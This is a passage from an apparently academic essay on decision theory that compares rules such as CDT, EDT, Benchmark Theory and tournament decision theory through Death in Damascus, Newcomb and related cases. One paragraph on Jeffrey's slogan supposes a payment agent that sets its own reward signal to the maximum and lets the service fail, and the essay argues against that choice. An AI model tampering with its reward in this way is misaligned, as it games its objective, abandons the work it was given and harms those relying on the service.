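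The nearly dominated case does not break the Pareto condition, because one self prefers Babylon. But it shows that the filter removes the violation in Reunion in Babylon without removing the feature of BT that caused it. Another of Podgorski's cases, Sister from Babylon, can be used to show that BT no longer satisfies Self-Sovereignty once the filter is added. In this case, if Death predicted that the traveller would go to Aleppo and he sets out for Babylon instead, Death's sister will meet him on the road and take him back to Death.

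| Option | Aleppo self | Damascus self | Babylon self | BT score without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1100 | 100 | −300 |
| Go to Damascus | 1000 | 0 | 1000 | −200 |
| Go to Babylon | 100 | −500 | −500 | −700 |

Staying in Aleppo dominates going to Babylon, so the filter removes Babylon. BT then compares the other two cities and ranks Aleppo first, with a score of −450 to Damascus's −550. If the Babylon self's value for going to Babylon rises from −500 to 1001, nothing dominates Babylon any more, so it counts towards the benchmarks. Aleppo's score becomes 100 − 400 = −300 and Damascus's becomes 0 − 200 = −200. Babylon now ranks first, but Damascus has also moved above Aleppo, although the Aleppo self and the Damascus self value every option as they did before.

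### CDT breaks Self-Sovereignty

CDT scores an option by taking a weighted average of the values that all the selves assign to it. If every self prefers A to B, A's average is higher whatever the weights, so CDT always satisfies the weaker Pareto condition. It satisfies the stronger one as long as the agent gives every option some chance of being chosen. If the agent is certain it won't choose C, the C-self's preference has no weight and can't break a tie when the other selves are indifferent.

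The trouble is that a self can strongly affect a contest between two options it hasn't chosen. In Brother in Babylon, another of Podgorski's variations, Death's more sadistic brother lives in Babylon and will torture and kill the traveller if he goes there. If Death foresaw that the traveller would go to Babylon, he leaves the killing to his brother and takes a holiday in Aleppo.

| Option | Aleppo self | Damascus self | Babylon self | Average |
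|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1100 | 100 | 433.3 |
| Go to Damascus | 1000 | 0 | 1000 | 666.7 |
| Go to Babylon | −500 | −500 | −500 | −500 |

If the traveller gives each choice a credence of 1/3, his CDT scores are the row averages and he should go to Damascus. If Aleppo and Damascus were his only options and he gave each equal credence, he should stay in Aleppo, which would score 600 to Damascus's 500. Going to Babylon is the worst option in every situation, but including the self who goes there changes which city he should choose.

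If Death would holiday in Damascus instead of Aleppo, the Babylon self's values for the three options become 1100, 0 and −500, and the other two columns don't change. Aleppo's average rises to 766.7 and Damascus's falls to 333.3, so under CDT the traveller should stay in Aleppo. Changing Death's holiday destination reverses the ranking of Aleppo and Damascus, even though he takes the holiday only if he predicted that the traveller would go to neither.

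Assuming equal credences is charitable to CDT, because if we let them vary, CDT violates Self-Sovereignty with just two options. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, CDT implies that a traveller who is 50% sure he will stay should stay, and that one who is 90% sure he will stay should go. But the two travellers have the same table, so by Self-Sovereignty they should rank the options the same way.

### The Self-Esteem Theorem

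Podgorski proves a related result about a condition stricter than Self-Sovereignty. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that adding or removing a third option does not change how two options compare. In his precise version, whether A ranks above, below or level with B must depend only on the table entries V_A(A), V_A(B), V_B(A) and V_B(B). Entries that involve a third option C may change the overall values of A and B, and the size of the gap between them, but not how they rank.

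He calls V_X(X), the value that each self gives to its own option, the option's self-esteem. The *Self-Esteem Theorem* states that under this independence condition, the comparison between A and B depends on V_A(A) and V_B(B) alone. The proof uses a table in which the letters stand for any numbers at all:

| Option | A-self | B-self | C-self |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | p | q | p |
| B | r | s | t |
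| C | p | u | p |

1. The four entries that matter for A against C are all p. Swapping A and C would leave them unchanged, so neither option can rank above the other, and O(A) = O(C).
2. It follows that A compares with B exactly as C compares with B.
3. The comparison of A with B depends on the self-esteem values p and s, together with r and q. The comparison of C with B depends on p and s, together with t and u.
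4. The two comparisons must agree whatever numbers we choose for r, q, t and u. So those four numbers make no difference, and only p and s matter.

Step 1 takes for granted that the rule treats options alike whatever their names, which is hard to object to.

An option's self-esteem is its EDT score. Podgorski concludes that EDT is the only reasonable rule of this kind that satisfies the independence condition, though some silly rules also satisfy it, such as one that ranks all options equally. He had wanted a rule that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but EDT recommends taking only one.

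The theorem also shows that independence conflicts with even the weaker Pareto condition. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has a self-esteem of 1000, taking two has a self-esteem of 1, and both selves prefer two. In a second problem with the same self-esteem values, the one-boxing self values two boxes at 0 and the two-boxing self values one box at 2, so both prefer one box. A rule that uses only self-esteem must rank the options the same way in both problems, so it fails to follow a unanimous preference in at least one of them.

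But a defender of the Pareto condition could respond by giving up independence, which many people think is too strict anyway. Briggs's result blocks some versions of this response. Self-Sovereignty lets a rule use everything that the A-self and the B-self think, including what they think of C, so any rule that satisfies Podgorski's independence condition also satisfies Self-Sovereignty. The reverse is not true, because BT without the filter satisfies Self-Sovereignty but not independence. If we add Babylon and Death's sister to Asymmetric Death in Damascus, BT switches from staying to going because of what the Aleppo self and the Damascus self think of Babylon. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* describes a similar switch in the Psychopath Button. If we add a third option that is worth −210 to a psychopath and −10 to anyone else, and choosing it is no evidence about whether one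 is a psychopath, BT ranks pressing the button above leaving it alone, by 10 to 0.

### Arrow's theorem and cardinal utilities

This resembles the best-known result in social choice theory, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a transitive collective ranking while satisfying the weaker Pareto condition, a version of independence, and the absence of a dictator. A dictator is a voter whose strict preferences always prevail. List writes that Amartya Sen and others took the result to show that *ordinal* preferences, which give only the order of the options, are not enough for satisfactory social choices.

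If the voters have *cardinal* utilities on a common scale, we can avoid Arrow's problem by adding the utilities and choosing the option with the highest total. This method respects unanimity and has no dictator, and the comparison between A and B depends only on how much each voter values A and B. Future selves have a common scale because they share one set of utilities. So in an online discussion of *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, one commenter suggested that using cardinal utilities might solve Briggs's problem too. Another replied that Briggs's result also applies to theories that use cardinal values.

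The reply is right. Podgorski's version of Self-Sovereignty already lets a rule use the exact values that the A-self and the B-self give to every option, and both proofs hold for rules that use them. Adding up the future selves' values is also the same as CDT with equal credences, which violates Self-Sovereignty in Brother in Babylon.

The reason that addition works for Arrow and not for Briggs is that their conditions exclude different parts of the table:

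| Condition | What can affect the ranking of A against B |
|---|---|
| Arrow's independence | What every voter thinks of A and B (two rows) |
| Self-Sovereignty | What the A-self and the B-self think of every option (two columns) |
| Podgorski's independence | What the A-self and the B-self think of A and B (four entries) |

Addition uses the two full rows, so it satisfies Arrow's condition but not Self-Sovereignty. Each new option adds a self that votes on all the others, which is how Babylon could change the totals for Aleppo and Damascus. In an ordinary election, a new candidate does not add a voter, so the existing candidates' totals stay the same.

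Briggs's theorem doesn't need a separate condition against dictators. If the C-self were a dictator, its preference would decide between A and B, which Self-Sovereignty already rules out. With a common scale, we can measure how strongly the C-self prefers B to A, but we still have to decide whether that preference should count.

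## Are Pareto and Self-Sovereignty reasonable demands on future selves?

When an agent has three or more options, its decision rule must violate either the Pareto condition or Self-Sovereignty. To decide which one to give up, we need to know the reasons for accepting each.

### The argument from regret

The case for the Pareto condition starts from regret. If every future self prefers A to B, then so does the self that results from choosing B, so an agent that chooses B can be sure in advance that it will wish it had chosen A. Choosing A would not lead to the same regret, because the self that results from choosing A also prefers A.

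Jeffrey's ratifiability test is stricter than the Pareto condition, and leaves the traveller in Death in Damascus with no permissible option. The Pareto condition forbids neither city, because his two future selves disagree about which is better, so its defenders don't have to explain what he should do when regret is unavoidable.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The main argument against the Pareto condition is that agents who break it in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Schwarz notes in *Why ain'cha rich?* that this is the only argument for taking one box that Ahmed discusses at any length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

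Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who has taken one box, and Chloe, who has taken two. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so over many games Erica can expect to average 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and Chloe 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. In a long enough run their actual averages will almost certainly be close to these figures, so Chloe can't blame the gap on bad luck.

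Causalists reply that the predictor fixed the riches beforehand. Lewis writes in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". By the time the two-boxers chose, there was no million for them to take. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Erica's left box was empty. Another player, Fred, could see $1,000,000 in his left box and took only that box, leaving $1,000 behind. Fred ended up richer than Erica, but she agrees that he chose badly. Erica replies that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice, whereas she and Chloe faced the same one.

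Chloe then proposes comparing the two options over the same long run of games. This gives four figures, which are the entries V_Y(X) for a 90% predictor:

| Option | Self who has taken one box | Self who has taken two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take two boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares $900,000 with $101,000, which come from different columns. Chloe compares figures within a column, where taking two boxes is always worth $1,000 more. Chloe eventually concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth one creates in the long run, not the wealth one has. The Pareto condition also relies on comparisons within columns, so someone who thinks Erica's comparison is right has no reason to accept the condition.

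Lewis looked for common ground, concluded that there was none, and called the dispute a standoff. He had hoped both sides would agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrational choices, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor who leaves the million only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is taking both boxes, then taking both is excellent evidence of a million, which makes it rational by EDT. The same contradiction arises if the choice is taking one box. A follower of EDT therefore can't knowingly face a predictor who richly rewards what EDT forbids, and can consistently go on treating riches as a sign of rationality.

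Others have tried to settle the dispute with cases in which followers of EDT predictably do worse. Arntzenius proposed one, but Ahmed and Price argue in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012) that it is subtly incoherent. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, Wells accepts the causalist reply to the original argument but offers what he considers a sound new riches argument against EDT.

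*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023) describes a case that needs no predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he spends two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes, red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and green with 90% probability if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red as well. His captors wipe his memory after each choice. John now sees red, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he does.

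If he doesn't pay, his credence that they will torture him is 0.9. If he pays, he might be in the second round and have seen green in the first. The two lights would then cancel out and leave a credence of 0.5. As he doesn't know which round he is in, his credence if he pays is between 0.5 and 0.9. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, provided he minds torture much more than losing a dollar.

Paying can't change how the coin landed, so both future selves would rather keep the dollar. EDT breaks the Pareto condition here as it does in Newcomb's problem, but this time it gains no money by doing so. The captors torture half of the prisoners who pay and half of those who don't, and those who follow the policy of paying lose an average of $1.09.

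A defender of EDT could borrow Erica's reply about Fred and compare only prisoners with the same evidence, here those looking at a red light. If we count each such moment equally, about 87% of the payers' red lights come before torture, compared with 90% of the non-payers'. But rigging the device saves nobody from torture, and payers get the better figure only because it shows them extra red lights, which are as common after heads as after tails. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their argument fails on one disputed view of self-locating belief, on which John learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once.

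An agent can also take one box without rejecting the Pareto condition. Under *functional decision theory*, as Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. If the predictor's forecast depends on that procedure, the agent cannot treat the contents of the opaque box as fixed when comparing its options. It therefore rejects the table that makes taking two boxes the unanimous choice. The theory also implies that John should not pay, because his decision procedure has no influence on the coin.

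### Does a third self have a stake?

The argument for Self-Sovereignty rests on which future selves could regret a choice. Suppose an agent has options A, B and C. Only the A-self can regret choosing A over B, and only the B-self can regret choosing B over A. The C-self exists only if the agent takes neither. It may regret choosing C, but that regret is about C and doesn't help to settle whether A is better than B.

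Giving the C-self a vote also lets an absurd option change which of the other options wins, as Babylon did in the traveller's choice between the other two cities. The result can depend on whether we count the absurd option as one option or several. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, the Aleppo self prefers Damascus by 900 and the Damascus self prefers Aleppo by 1100, so Aleppo wins an equally weighted vote by 200. If we add a Babylon self who prefers Damascus by 150, Aleppo still wins by 50. But if there are two roads to Babylon and we count each as an option, there are two Babylon selves, and Damascus wins by 100. CDT avoids this problem because splitting an option also splits the agent's credence that it will take that option.

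The objection to Self-Sovereignty is that the agent may choose C. If it is 80% confident that it will, the C-self's credences make up most of its present view of the world, so comparing A and B without them seems to ignore most of what the agent believes.

One reply is that the agent should compare A and B on the assumption that it will choose one of them. Its credence in a causal situation is then

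Pr(C_i | A or B) = [Pr(A) × Pr(C_i | A) + Pr(B) × Pr(C_i | B)] / [Pr(A) + Pr(B)].

The C-self does not appear in this formula. In Brother in Babylon, for example, a traveller who expects to go to Babylon also expects Death to be on holiday in Aleppo. But if he goes to Aleppo or Damascus instead, Death almost certainly foresaw it and took no holiday. A strict follower of CDT will reject this reply, because CDT uses the same unconditional credences to evaluate every option.

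The C-self's opinion does matter if we also want the ranking to provide a fallback. Suppose the agent chooses box C but can't open the lid. The predictor probably foresaw that it would choose C, so the C-self's evidence is the right evidence for choosing between A and B. However, this is a new decision with two options, made by an agent that has already tried to take C. Self-Sovereignty is therefore reasonable for comparing A and B as first choices, but an agent shouldn't use the same ranking to pick a second choice.

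### Voters who will never exist

These voters may seem to have no stakes, because all but one of them will never exist. In politics, people have votes partly to protect their interests, and a self who never exists has no interests to protect.

If only the self who will exist gets a vote, the result of the vote determines who the voter is. In Death in Damascus, whichever city wins, that voter prefers the other one. This restriction leads back to Jeffrey's ratifiability test, which neither city passes.

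A better answer is that a future self's vote represents something the present agent already believes. V_Y(X) combines the agent's own utilities with its credences on the assumption that it chooses Y, so no other agent has to exist. Those credences matter because, as *Back to ratificationism?* argues, a rational agent should take into account what its choice would reveal.

This interpretation keeps both conditions but changes the argument for them. Under the Pareto condition, A ranks above B if A looks better whatever the agent's choice reveals. Under Self-Sovereignty, a comparison of A and B ignores anything that only choosing C would reveal. The case for Self-Sovereignty then depends on which evidence is relevant rather than on fairness to the selves.

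### Jeffrey's slogan and wireheading

Jeffrey's advice to choose for the person you expect to become faces a different objection. In an online discussion of *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, a commenter called the advice a bad mantra because it seems to endorse wireheading, which is tampering with your own brain or reward signal to feel satisfied whatever happens. The person you became by wireheading would be delighted that you had chosen it.

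Another commenter replied that Briggs is mainly concerned with choices that change an agent's credences, not its preferences. If values are shared, all future selves use the same utilities. Suppose the company's payment agent could set its own reward signal to the maximum and let the service fail. It now values that outcome at −100 and doing its job at 0. If tampering would make it value a full signal at 100, then it should tamper on a literal reading of Jeffrey's slogan. But if values are shared, the self that has tampered still values the outcome at −100. Both selves then prefer that the agent do its job, so tampering violates even the weaker Pareto condition.

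However, this answer works by excluding changes in values. An agent whose values really would change, such as Pettigrew's prospective parent, still needs to know which self's values to use.

Shared values also don't rule out choices that distort beliefs. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed that EDT doesn't recommend taking a pill that makes you think everything is fantastic. Taking the pill is no evidence that things are going well, so the agent's present credence that they are going well is no higher conditional on taking it. V_Y(X) uses those conditional credences too. The "person you expect to become" must therefore be someone who has learned of the choice and updated on it, whatever else the choice would do to their mind.

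John's case is harder because he changes what his evidence will be, without changing his values or taking a pill. He should still pay under EDT, even though his earlier and later selves share the same values, but the Pareto condition rules out paying.

### Can an agent predict a choice it is still making?

If future selves do vote, we have to decide how much weight each one gets. CDT weights each self by the agent's credence that it will choose that self's option. Spohn, Levi and others deny that an agent can have such credences while it is still choosing, a thesis known as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

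Rabinowicz critically examines one argument for this thesis, which depends on a link between credences and betting, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). Normally, someone with credence 0.7 in rain will pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee by the equivalent of $1, and we offer it bets on its choosing coffee. It will pay $9 for a bet that returns $11, because the $2 gain is worth more to it than having tea. But it will refuse to pay $1 for a bet that returns $1.50, because the 50-cent gain is worth less. No single credence fits both decisions, since the agent accepts a price of 82% of the prize but refuses one of 67%. Its bets reflect how much money it would take to change its choice, not how likely it thinks it is to choose coffee.

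*Tournament Decision Theory* lists other arguments for the thesis, including Levi's that such credences are inconsistent with seeing oneself as free and Huw Price's that an agent can't have enough evidence for them during deliberation. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) traces the difference between predicting and deciding to the reasons involved. To predict that you will lose, you consider what makes it likely, just as you would for anybody else, whereas deciding to lose calls for another kind of reason.

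In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects many of these arguments and suggests several theoretical uses for credences about one's own options. Vavova replies in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it. The disagreement may be partly about words. Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that the thesis holds if we define credence by betting behaviour, as Frank Ramsey did, but that we can easily extend the definition so that the thesis fails.

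Lewis argues only that someone who is still deliberating can't be certain what they will do, because their credences conditional on the other options would then be undefined. They can still have credences between 0 and 1 about what they will do.

Even if an agent can have these credences, it doesn't follow that they should serve as voting weights. The lazy traveller's forecast that he will stay at home may be accurate and still give him no reason to leave. This objection to CDT's weights doesn't assume that deliberation excludes prediction.

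Rejecting all such credences might also undermine EDT and the table of future selves. On some accounts, an agent can have a credence conditional on an act only if it also has a credence that it will perform the act. According to *Tournament Decision Theory*, Spohn suggested avoiding this problem by letting the agent have gaps in its unconditional credences, as long as they could be filled in a way that fits its conditional ones.

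### When every voter exists

The objection to merely possible voters doesn't apply to the company's two copies, since both exist. Their weights in a vote also don't have to depend on a forecast of the result. For example, the company could give Copy 2 more weight for its better record of spotting faults, which stays the same however likely the change is to ship.

The argument for Self-Sovereignty, by contrast, depends on only one self surviving. Suppose a third copy wants to release the change to 1% of customers first. If the company rejects that option and must either ship or hold, the third copy still exists and still wants the service to work. It may also have read something that the other two haven't. So it has as much of a stake as they do, even though they proposed the remaining options, and the company has no reason to ignore its view.

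The argument from regret does carry over to copies. If all the copies prefer A and the company chooses B, they will all still be there to regret it, unless they change their minds after sharing what they know. This could happen even though they all preferred A, because each copy may have different evidence.

The riches argument can arise among copies when one copy's choice is evidence about another's. As Armstrong shows, what agents in related problems should do depends on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards each other. Suppose that in Conitzer's two-car example, driving defensively leaves a car's own owner worse off by 1 and the other owner better off by 3. A car that cares only about its own owner does better by 1 if it drives aggressively, whatever the other car does. If both cars count both owners equally, each does better by 2 if it drives defensively, whatever the other does.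 With these payoffs, shared values remove the conflict between EDT and the Pareto condition.

They don't remove it in every case. Isaacs and Levinstein suggest a version of John's problem in which he has a twin instead of a memory gap, and both twins are sure they will make the same choice. Even if each twin cares as much about the other as about himself, following EDT can still lead both to pay for a less informative light.

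## Which rules escape the conflict, and at what cost?

The proofs that Pareto and Self-Sovereignty conflict assume that a decision rule handles every possible table of future selves. The longer proof also assumes that the rule puts all the options in one transitive ranking. A rule can avoid the conflict by giving up either assumption. Another approach gives up Self-Sovereignty by keeping CDT's weighted vote, but lets deliberation adjust the weights.

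### Comparing two options at a time

In *Tournament Decision Theory*, Podgorski proposes that the options compete in pairs, like teams in a round-robin tournament. X defeats Y if

V_X(X) − V_X(Y) + V_Y(X) − V_Y(Y) > 0,

and the two tie if the sum is 0. The first two terms measure how strongly the X-self prefers X to Y, and the last two measure how strongly the Y-self does. Each match is therefore an equally weighted vote between the two selves who would have chosen those options. With only two options this gives the same verdicts as BT.

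In the cycle of three selves, the A-self and the B-self each prefer A to B by 1, so A defeats B by 2. By the same calculation, B defeats C by 2 and C defeats A by 2. These results are consistent because defeats don't have to be transitive.

Defeat satisfies Self-Sovereignty, since a match between A and B doesn't use the C-self's column. It also satisfies the weaker Pareto condition, because if every self prefers A to B, then the A-self and the B-self do. It fails the stronger Pareto condition, because A and B tie when the A-self and the B-self are both indifferent, even if the C-self prefers one of them. Podgorski's comparisons also give up transitivity.

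They also avoid the Self-Esteem Theorem. Its proof starts with a tie between A and C and relies on both comparing with B in the same way. That follows only if all three options lie on one scale. In a tournament, A and C can tie even though A defeats B and B defeats C.

### From defeats to permissible options

When defeats form a cycle, a list of them doesn't settle what an agent may do. A *tournament solution* is a rule for picking the winners, which are the permissible options. Podgorski mostly uses the *top cycle*, the smallest set whose members all defeat every option outside it. He considers several other solutions, including the *uncovered set*, which leaves out any option that another one covers. X covers Y if everything that defeats X also defeats Y, and either something defeats Y but not X or X defeats something that Y does not.

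The two solutions can differ when there are four options. Suppose A defeats B and C, B defeats C and D, C defeats D, and D defeats A. The top cycle contains all four, but the uncovered set leaves out C because B covers it. B defeats C, and the only option that defeats B, which is A, also defeats C. Podgorski says that every plausible alternative to the top cycle picks some subset of it, but doesn't claim that the top cycle is the best solution.

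In the three-self cycle, each option wins one match and loses one, so both solutions make all three permissible. If one option defeats all the others, both solutions make it the only permissible choice. In all the Babylon cases, that option is Aleppo. It defeats Damascus by 200 whatever awaits the traveller in Babylon, and it also defeats Babylon. In Reunion in Babylon, BT without its filter sends the traveller to Babylon, even though Babylon loses to Aleppo by 101 and to Damascus by 1. Making Babylon nearly dominated changes these margins by only a hundred-billionth, so he should still stay in Aleppo.

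Dicing with Death, a case that Podgorski takes from Ahmed, adds a coin to the original Death in Damascus. For a fee of 1, the traveller can let a coin toss decide where he goes, and Death cannot predict how it will land. If the self who has bought the toss thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, the table is:

| Option | Aleppo self | Damascus self | Coin self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 0 | 1000 | 500 |
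| Go to Damascus | 1000 | 0 | 500 |
| Toss the coin | 499 | 499 | 499 |

Intuitively, he should pay for the toss, which gives him an even chance of surviving. Under CDT he should not, because whatever probabilities he assigns to Death's location, at least one city scores 500 or more, while the coin always scores 499.

In the tournament, the coin self would rather have gone straight to a city, by 1 point, while each city's self would rather have tossed the coin, by 499. The coin therefore defeats each city by 498 and is the only permissible option. It would lose an equally weighted vote among all three selves, with 1497 points to each city's 1500. Aleppo gets 1000 of its points in that vote from the Damascus self, whose preferences don't count in the tournament's match between Aleppo and the coin.

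### When every self prefers something else

Podgorski calls one option dominated if another is better by every self's lights, which is when the weaker Pareto condition applies. He shows that under the top cycle:

- a dominated option is never obligatory, and is permissible only if the option that dominates it is permissible too
- an option that dominates all the others is obligatory
- adding an impermissible option never changes which of the others are permissible
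- adding a dominated option never makes a permissible option impermissible.

These results leave open whether an agent may choose a dominated option when the option that dominates it is also permissible. Three Crates, a case from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, is nearly an example. If a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take crate A, she put $1,000 in A and $1,001 in B. If she foresaw B, she put $1 in C. If she foresaw C, she left all three empty. B defeats A by 1, C defeats B by 1 and A defeats C by 1,000, so all three are permissible. If A and B were the only crates, taking A would be impermissible.

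Podgorski accepts this result and finds it no worse than the alternative. Hare and Hedden argue that a self-aware follower of CDT would refuse every option that, once chosen, looks worse than another, and so would have to take C, which will be empty.

In Three Crates, two of the selves are indifferent between A and B, so permitting A conflicts only with the stronger Pareto condition. But we can change the payoffs so that B always pays $1 more than A:

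| Option | A-self | B-self | C-self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| Take B | 1001 | 1 | 1 |
| Take C | 0 | 3 | 0 |

B now defeats A by 2, C defeats B by 1, and A defeats C by 1000. All three are still permissible, so the agent may take A even though every self prefers B to A. Podgorski's pairwise comparisons satisfy the weaker Pareto condition, but the choices he derives from them may violate it.

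This is hard to repair from within the theory. The uncovered set gives the same answer, since each option again wins one match and loses one. Adding up each option's winning and losing margins would put A far ahead, at +998 to B's +1. Removing dominated options first, as Wedgwood does, would leave only B and C. C defeats B, so the agent would have to take C and get nothing. The example also shows that adding a dominated option can create a permission, although it can't take one away. The agent may take B only when A is also available, even though every self thinks A is worse than B.

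### Graded ratifiability

David James Barnett's *graded ratifiability* uses the same comparison between two options. An option passes Jeffrey's test if it looks best once chosen, and Barnett also measures by how much. In *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, Gallow writes the measure as R(X, Y) = V_X(X) − V_X(Y). If R(X, Y) is greater than R(Y, X), the agent must choose X. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, staying has a grade of −900 and going has a grade of −1100, so the traveller should stay even though neither option passes Jeffrey's test.

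According to Podgorski, Barnett did not turn this into a general theory of what to do, because a third option creates difficulties. Not generalizing it avoids having to permit a dominated option, but leaves choices among three or more options without an answer.

Jack Spencer objects to the two-option rule itself, and his objection applies equally to Podgorski. In Gallow's version, Amelia must take one of two envelopes. Her fairy godfather put $1 in envelope *a* if he predicted she would take *a*, or $2 in envelope *b* if he predicted she would take *b*. He left the other envelope empty, and she is certain that he predicted correctly. Envelope *b* has a grade of 2 and *a* has a grade of 1, so under the rule she must take *b*. But if she knows that she will take *a*, she also knows that *a* holds $1 and *b* is empty. Spencer thinks it is undeniable that an agent may choose an option that it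 knows it will choose and knows to be the best.

Gallow replies that CDT breaks this principle too. Suppose that envelope *c* holds $1 if the predictor foresaw *c*, envelope *d* holds $1,000 if she foresaw *d*, and Casey is 99.9% sure that he will take *c*. If he does take it, and has good enough evidence that he will, he can know that *c* is the better envelope. Yet under CDT *c* scores 0.999 and *d* scores 1, so he must take *d*. Gallow concludes that the principle is false, because knowledge leaves some chance of error and a small chance can matter a great deal, which is why people can reasonably buy insurance that they know they won't need.

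This reply works better for Casey than for Amelia. Casey's small chance of a large prize can explain why he should take *d*. But if Amelia is almost certain that she will take *a*, the expected value of *b* is close to nothing given her present credences. The rule still requires her to take *b* because it ignores those credences, which is also why the lazy traveller's forecast cannot change what it requires.

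### Agents that know their own minds

The tickle defence keeps both Pareto and Self-Sovereignty but restricts the tables to which they apply. If an agent learns nothing new about its situation from its choice, its future selves agree, and ranking the options by the values they share satisfies both conditions. The rule therefore gives up what social choice theorists call unrestricted domain, the requirement that a rule cover every table.

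A smoker may notice a craving, but not every agent has such a sign to go by. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out Ellery Eells's argument that a rational agent always has something that does the same job, a *metatickle*: a full description T of its own beliefs and desires. The argument has four steps:

1. Something in the agent's make-up causes both its choice and the prediction.
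2. In a rational agent, this common cause can affect the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires.
3. Once the agent knows T, its choice therefore tells it nothing more about the common cause.
4. So its choice tells it nothing more about the box, and Pr(full | one box, T) = Pr(full | two boxes, T).

Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever that shared credence is, so the agent should take both under both EDT and CDT.

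The argument doesn't explain how an agent comes to know T while it is still deciding. Brian Skyrms modelled the process and found that it can stop before the agent is certain what it will do. In his model, the agent becomes more confident that it will choose whichever option currently has the higher EDT score. The gap between Pr(full | one box) and Pr(full | two boxes) shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice. An undecided agent starts with a large gap, so one-boxing scores higher and the agent becomes more confident that it will take one box. This confidence narrows the gap, and when the gap reaches 0.001 the two options have equal scores. The agent stops there, almost but not completely sure that it will take one box.

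Eells replied that an agent under pressure to act will avoid such indecision. Huttegger objects that this adds something to EDT beyond the agent's beliefs and desires, and that it is unclear whether urgency would lead to two-boxing.

Huttegger instead keeps Skyrms's rule for how the agent's leaning changes, but lets the two conditional credences move towards each other throughout deliberation, however undecided the agent is. Once they are equal, they stay equal. The agent may still lean towards one box at first. But when its options tie, it keeps examining its own attitudes, the gap between the credences falls below 0.001, and two-boxing starts to look better. It ends up certain that it will take both boxes.

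The result therefore assumes that the gap keeps closing. Huttegger thinks this is reasonable if the agent has access to its beliefs and desires and reflecting on them continues to reveal information. He accepts that deliberation doesn't always continue to reveal information.

In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) shows that even when the gap closes, the choice can depend on how it closes. In Khan's example, a traveller can stay at home or flee. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and fleeing reduces the value of either outcome by 1. Let h be her credence that Death is away from her home if she stays, and f her credence that Death is away from her home if she flees. Staying is worth 10h and fleeing 9 − 10f, so staying is better if h + f is above 0.9, and fleeing is better if it is below.

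If Death is right 99% of the time, h is 0.01 and f is 0.99. If the two credences meet halfway, both become 0.5 and she stays. If f falls to 0.01, she flees. Khan finds meeting halfway the most plausible path, but Huttegger's assumptions don't require it. In Newcomb's problem, the meeting point doesn't affect the choice, because taking both boxes is always better once the credences are equal.

### Predictors and identical copies

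The tickle defence can hold even if the predictor is accurate. The predictor may have started from the same beliefs and desires that the agent knows about, and followed the agent's reasoning to two-boxing. In one version of Huttegger's model, the agent becomes certain that it will take both boxes and that the opaque one is empty. The prediction was correct, but the agent now believes that the box would be empty even if it took only one.

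The defence fails if the agent thinks the predictor knows something about how the agent decides that the agent can't discover by reflection. In that case, one-boxing is still a sign that the box is full, even given T. Huttegger says that such an agent does not act with "integrity", because it expects something other than its beliefs, desires and decision rule to influence its choice. Lewis had already objected that decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational or don't fully know themselves. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of the theories. That is fair when comparing EDT with CDT, but an agent that doubts its self-knowledge still has to choose. A developer who has run a program a thousand times on the same input may well know more about what the program will do than it can learn by examining its own reasons.

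For copies, whether the defence works depends on what happens after they have reasoned. Jeffrey applied his version of it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners decides whether to inform on the other. He held that a prisoner who knows his own preference at the end of deliberation already knows nearly as much about the other's choice as he will after acting. This reasoning holds for copies that reason alike and then make independent random draws. If each copy knows that it has a 70% chance of cooperating, it learns nothing about the other's draw from its own.

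But suppose the copies are deterministic and receive exactly the same input. They then act identically, even if they depart from their reasons at the last moment. As long as T leaves the choice open, each copy's choice is conclusive evidence about the other's, so the defence fails for identical copies. If T settles the choice, the agent is certain what it will do, and its credences conditional on doing anything else are undefined on the standard definition.

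Either way, the defence is little help to the company's two copies, because neither can learn what the other has read by knowing its own mind.

### Deliberating until nothing changes

Arntzenius and Joyce's deliberational CDT keeps the weighted vote but lets the agent revise the weights until no further change looks worthwhile. In the original Death in Damascus, the traveller ends with a credence of 0.5 that he will stay. Both cities then score 500, so the scores don't settle which one he should choose, though he still has to choose.

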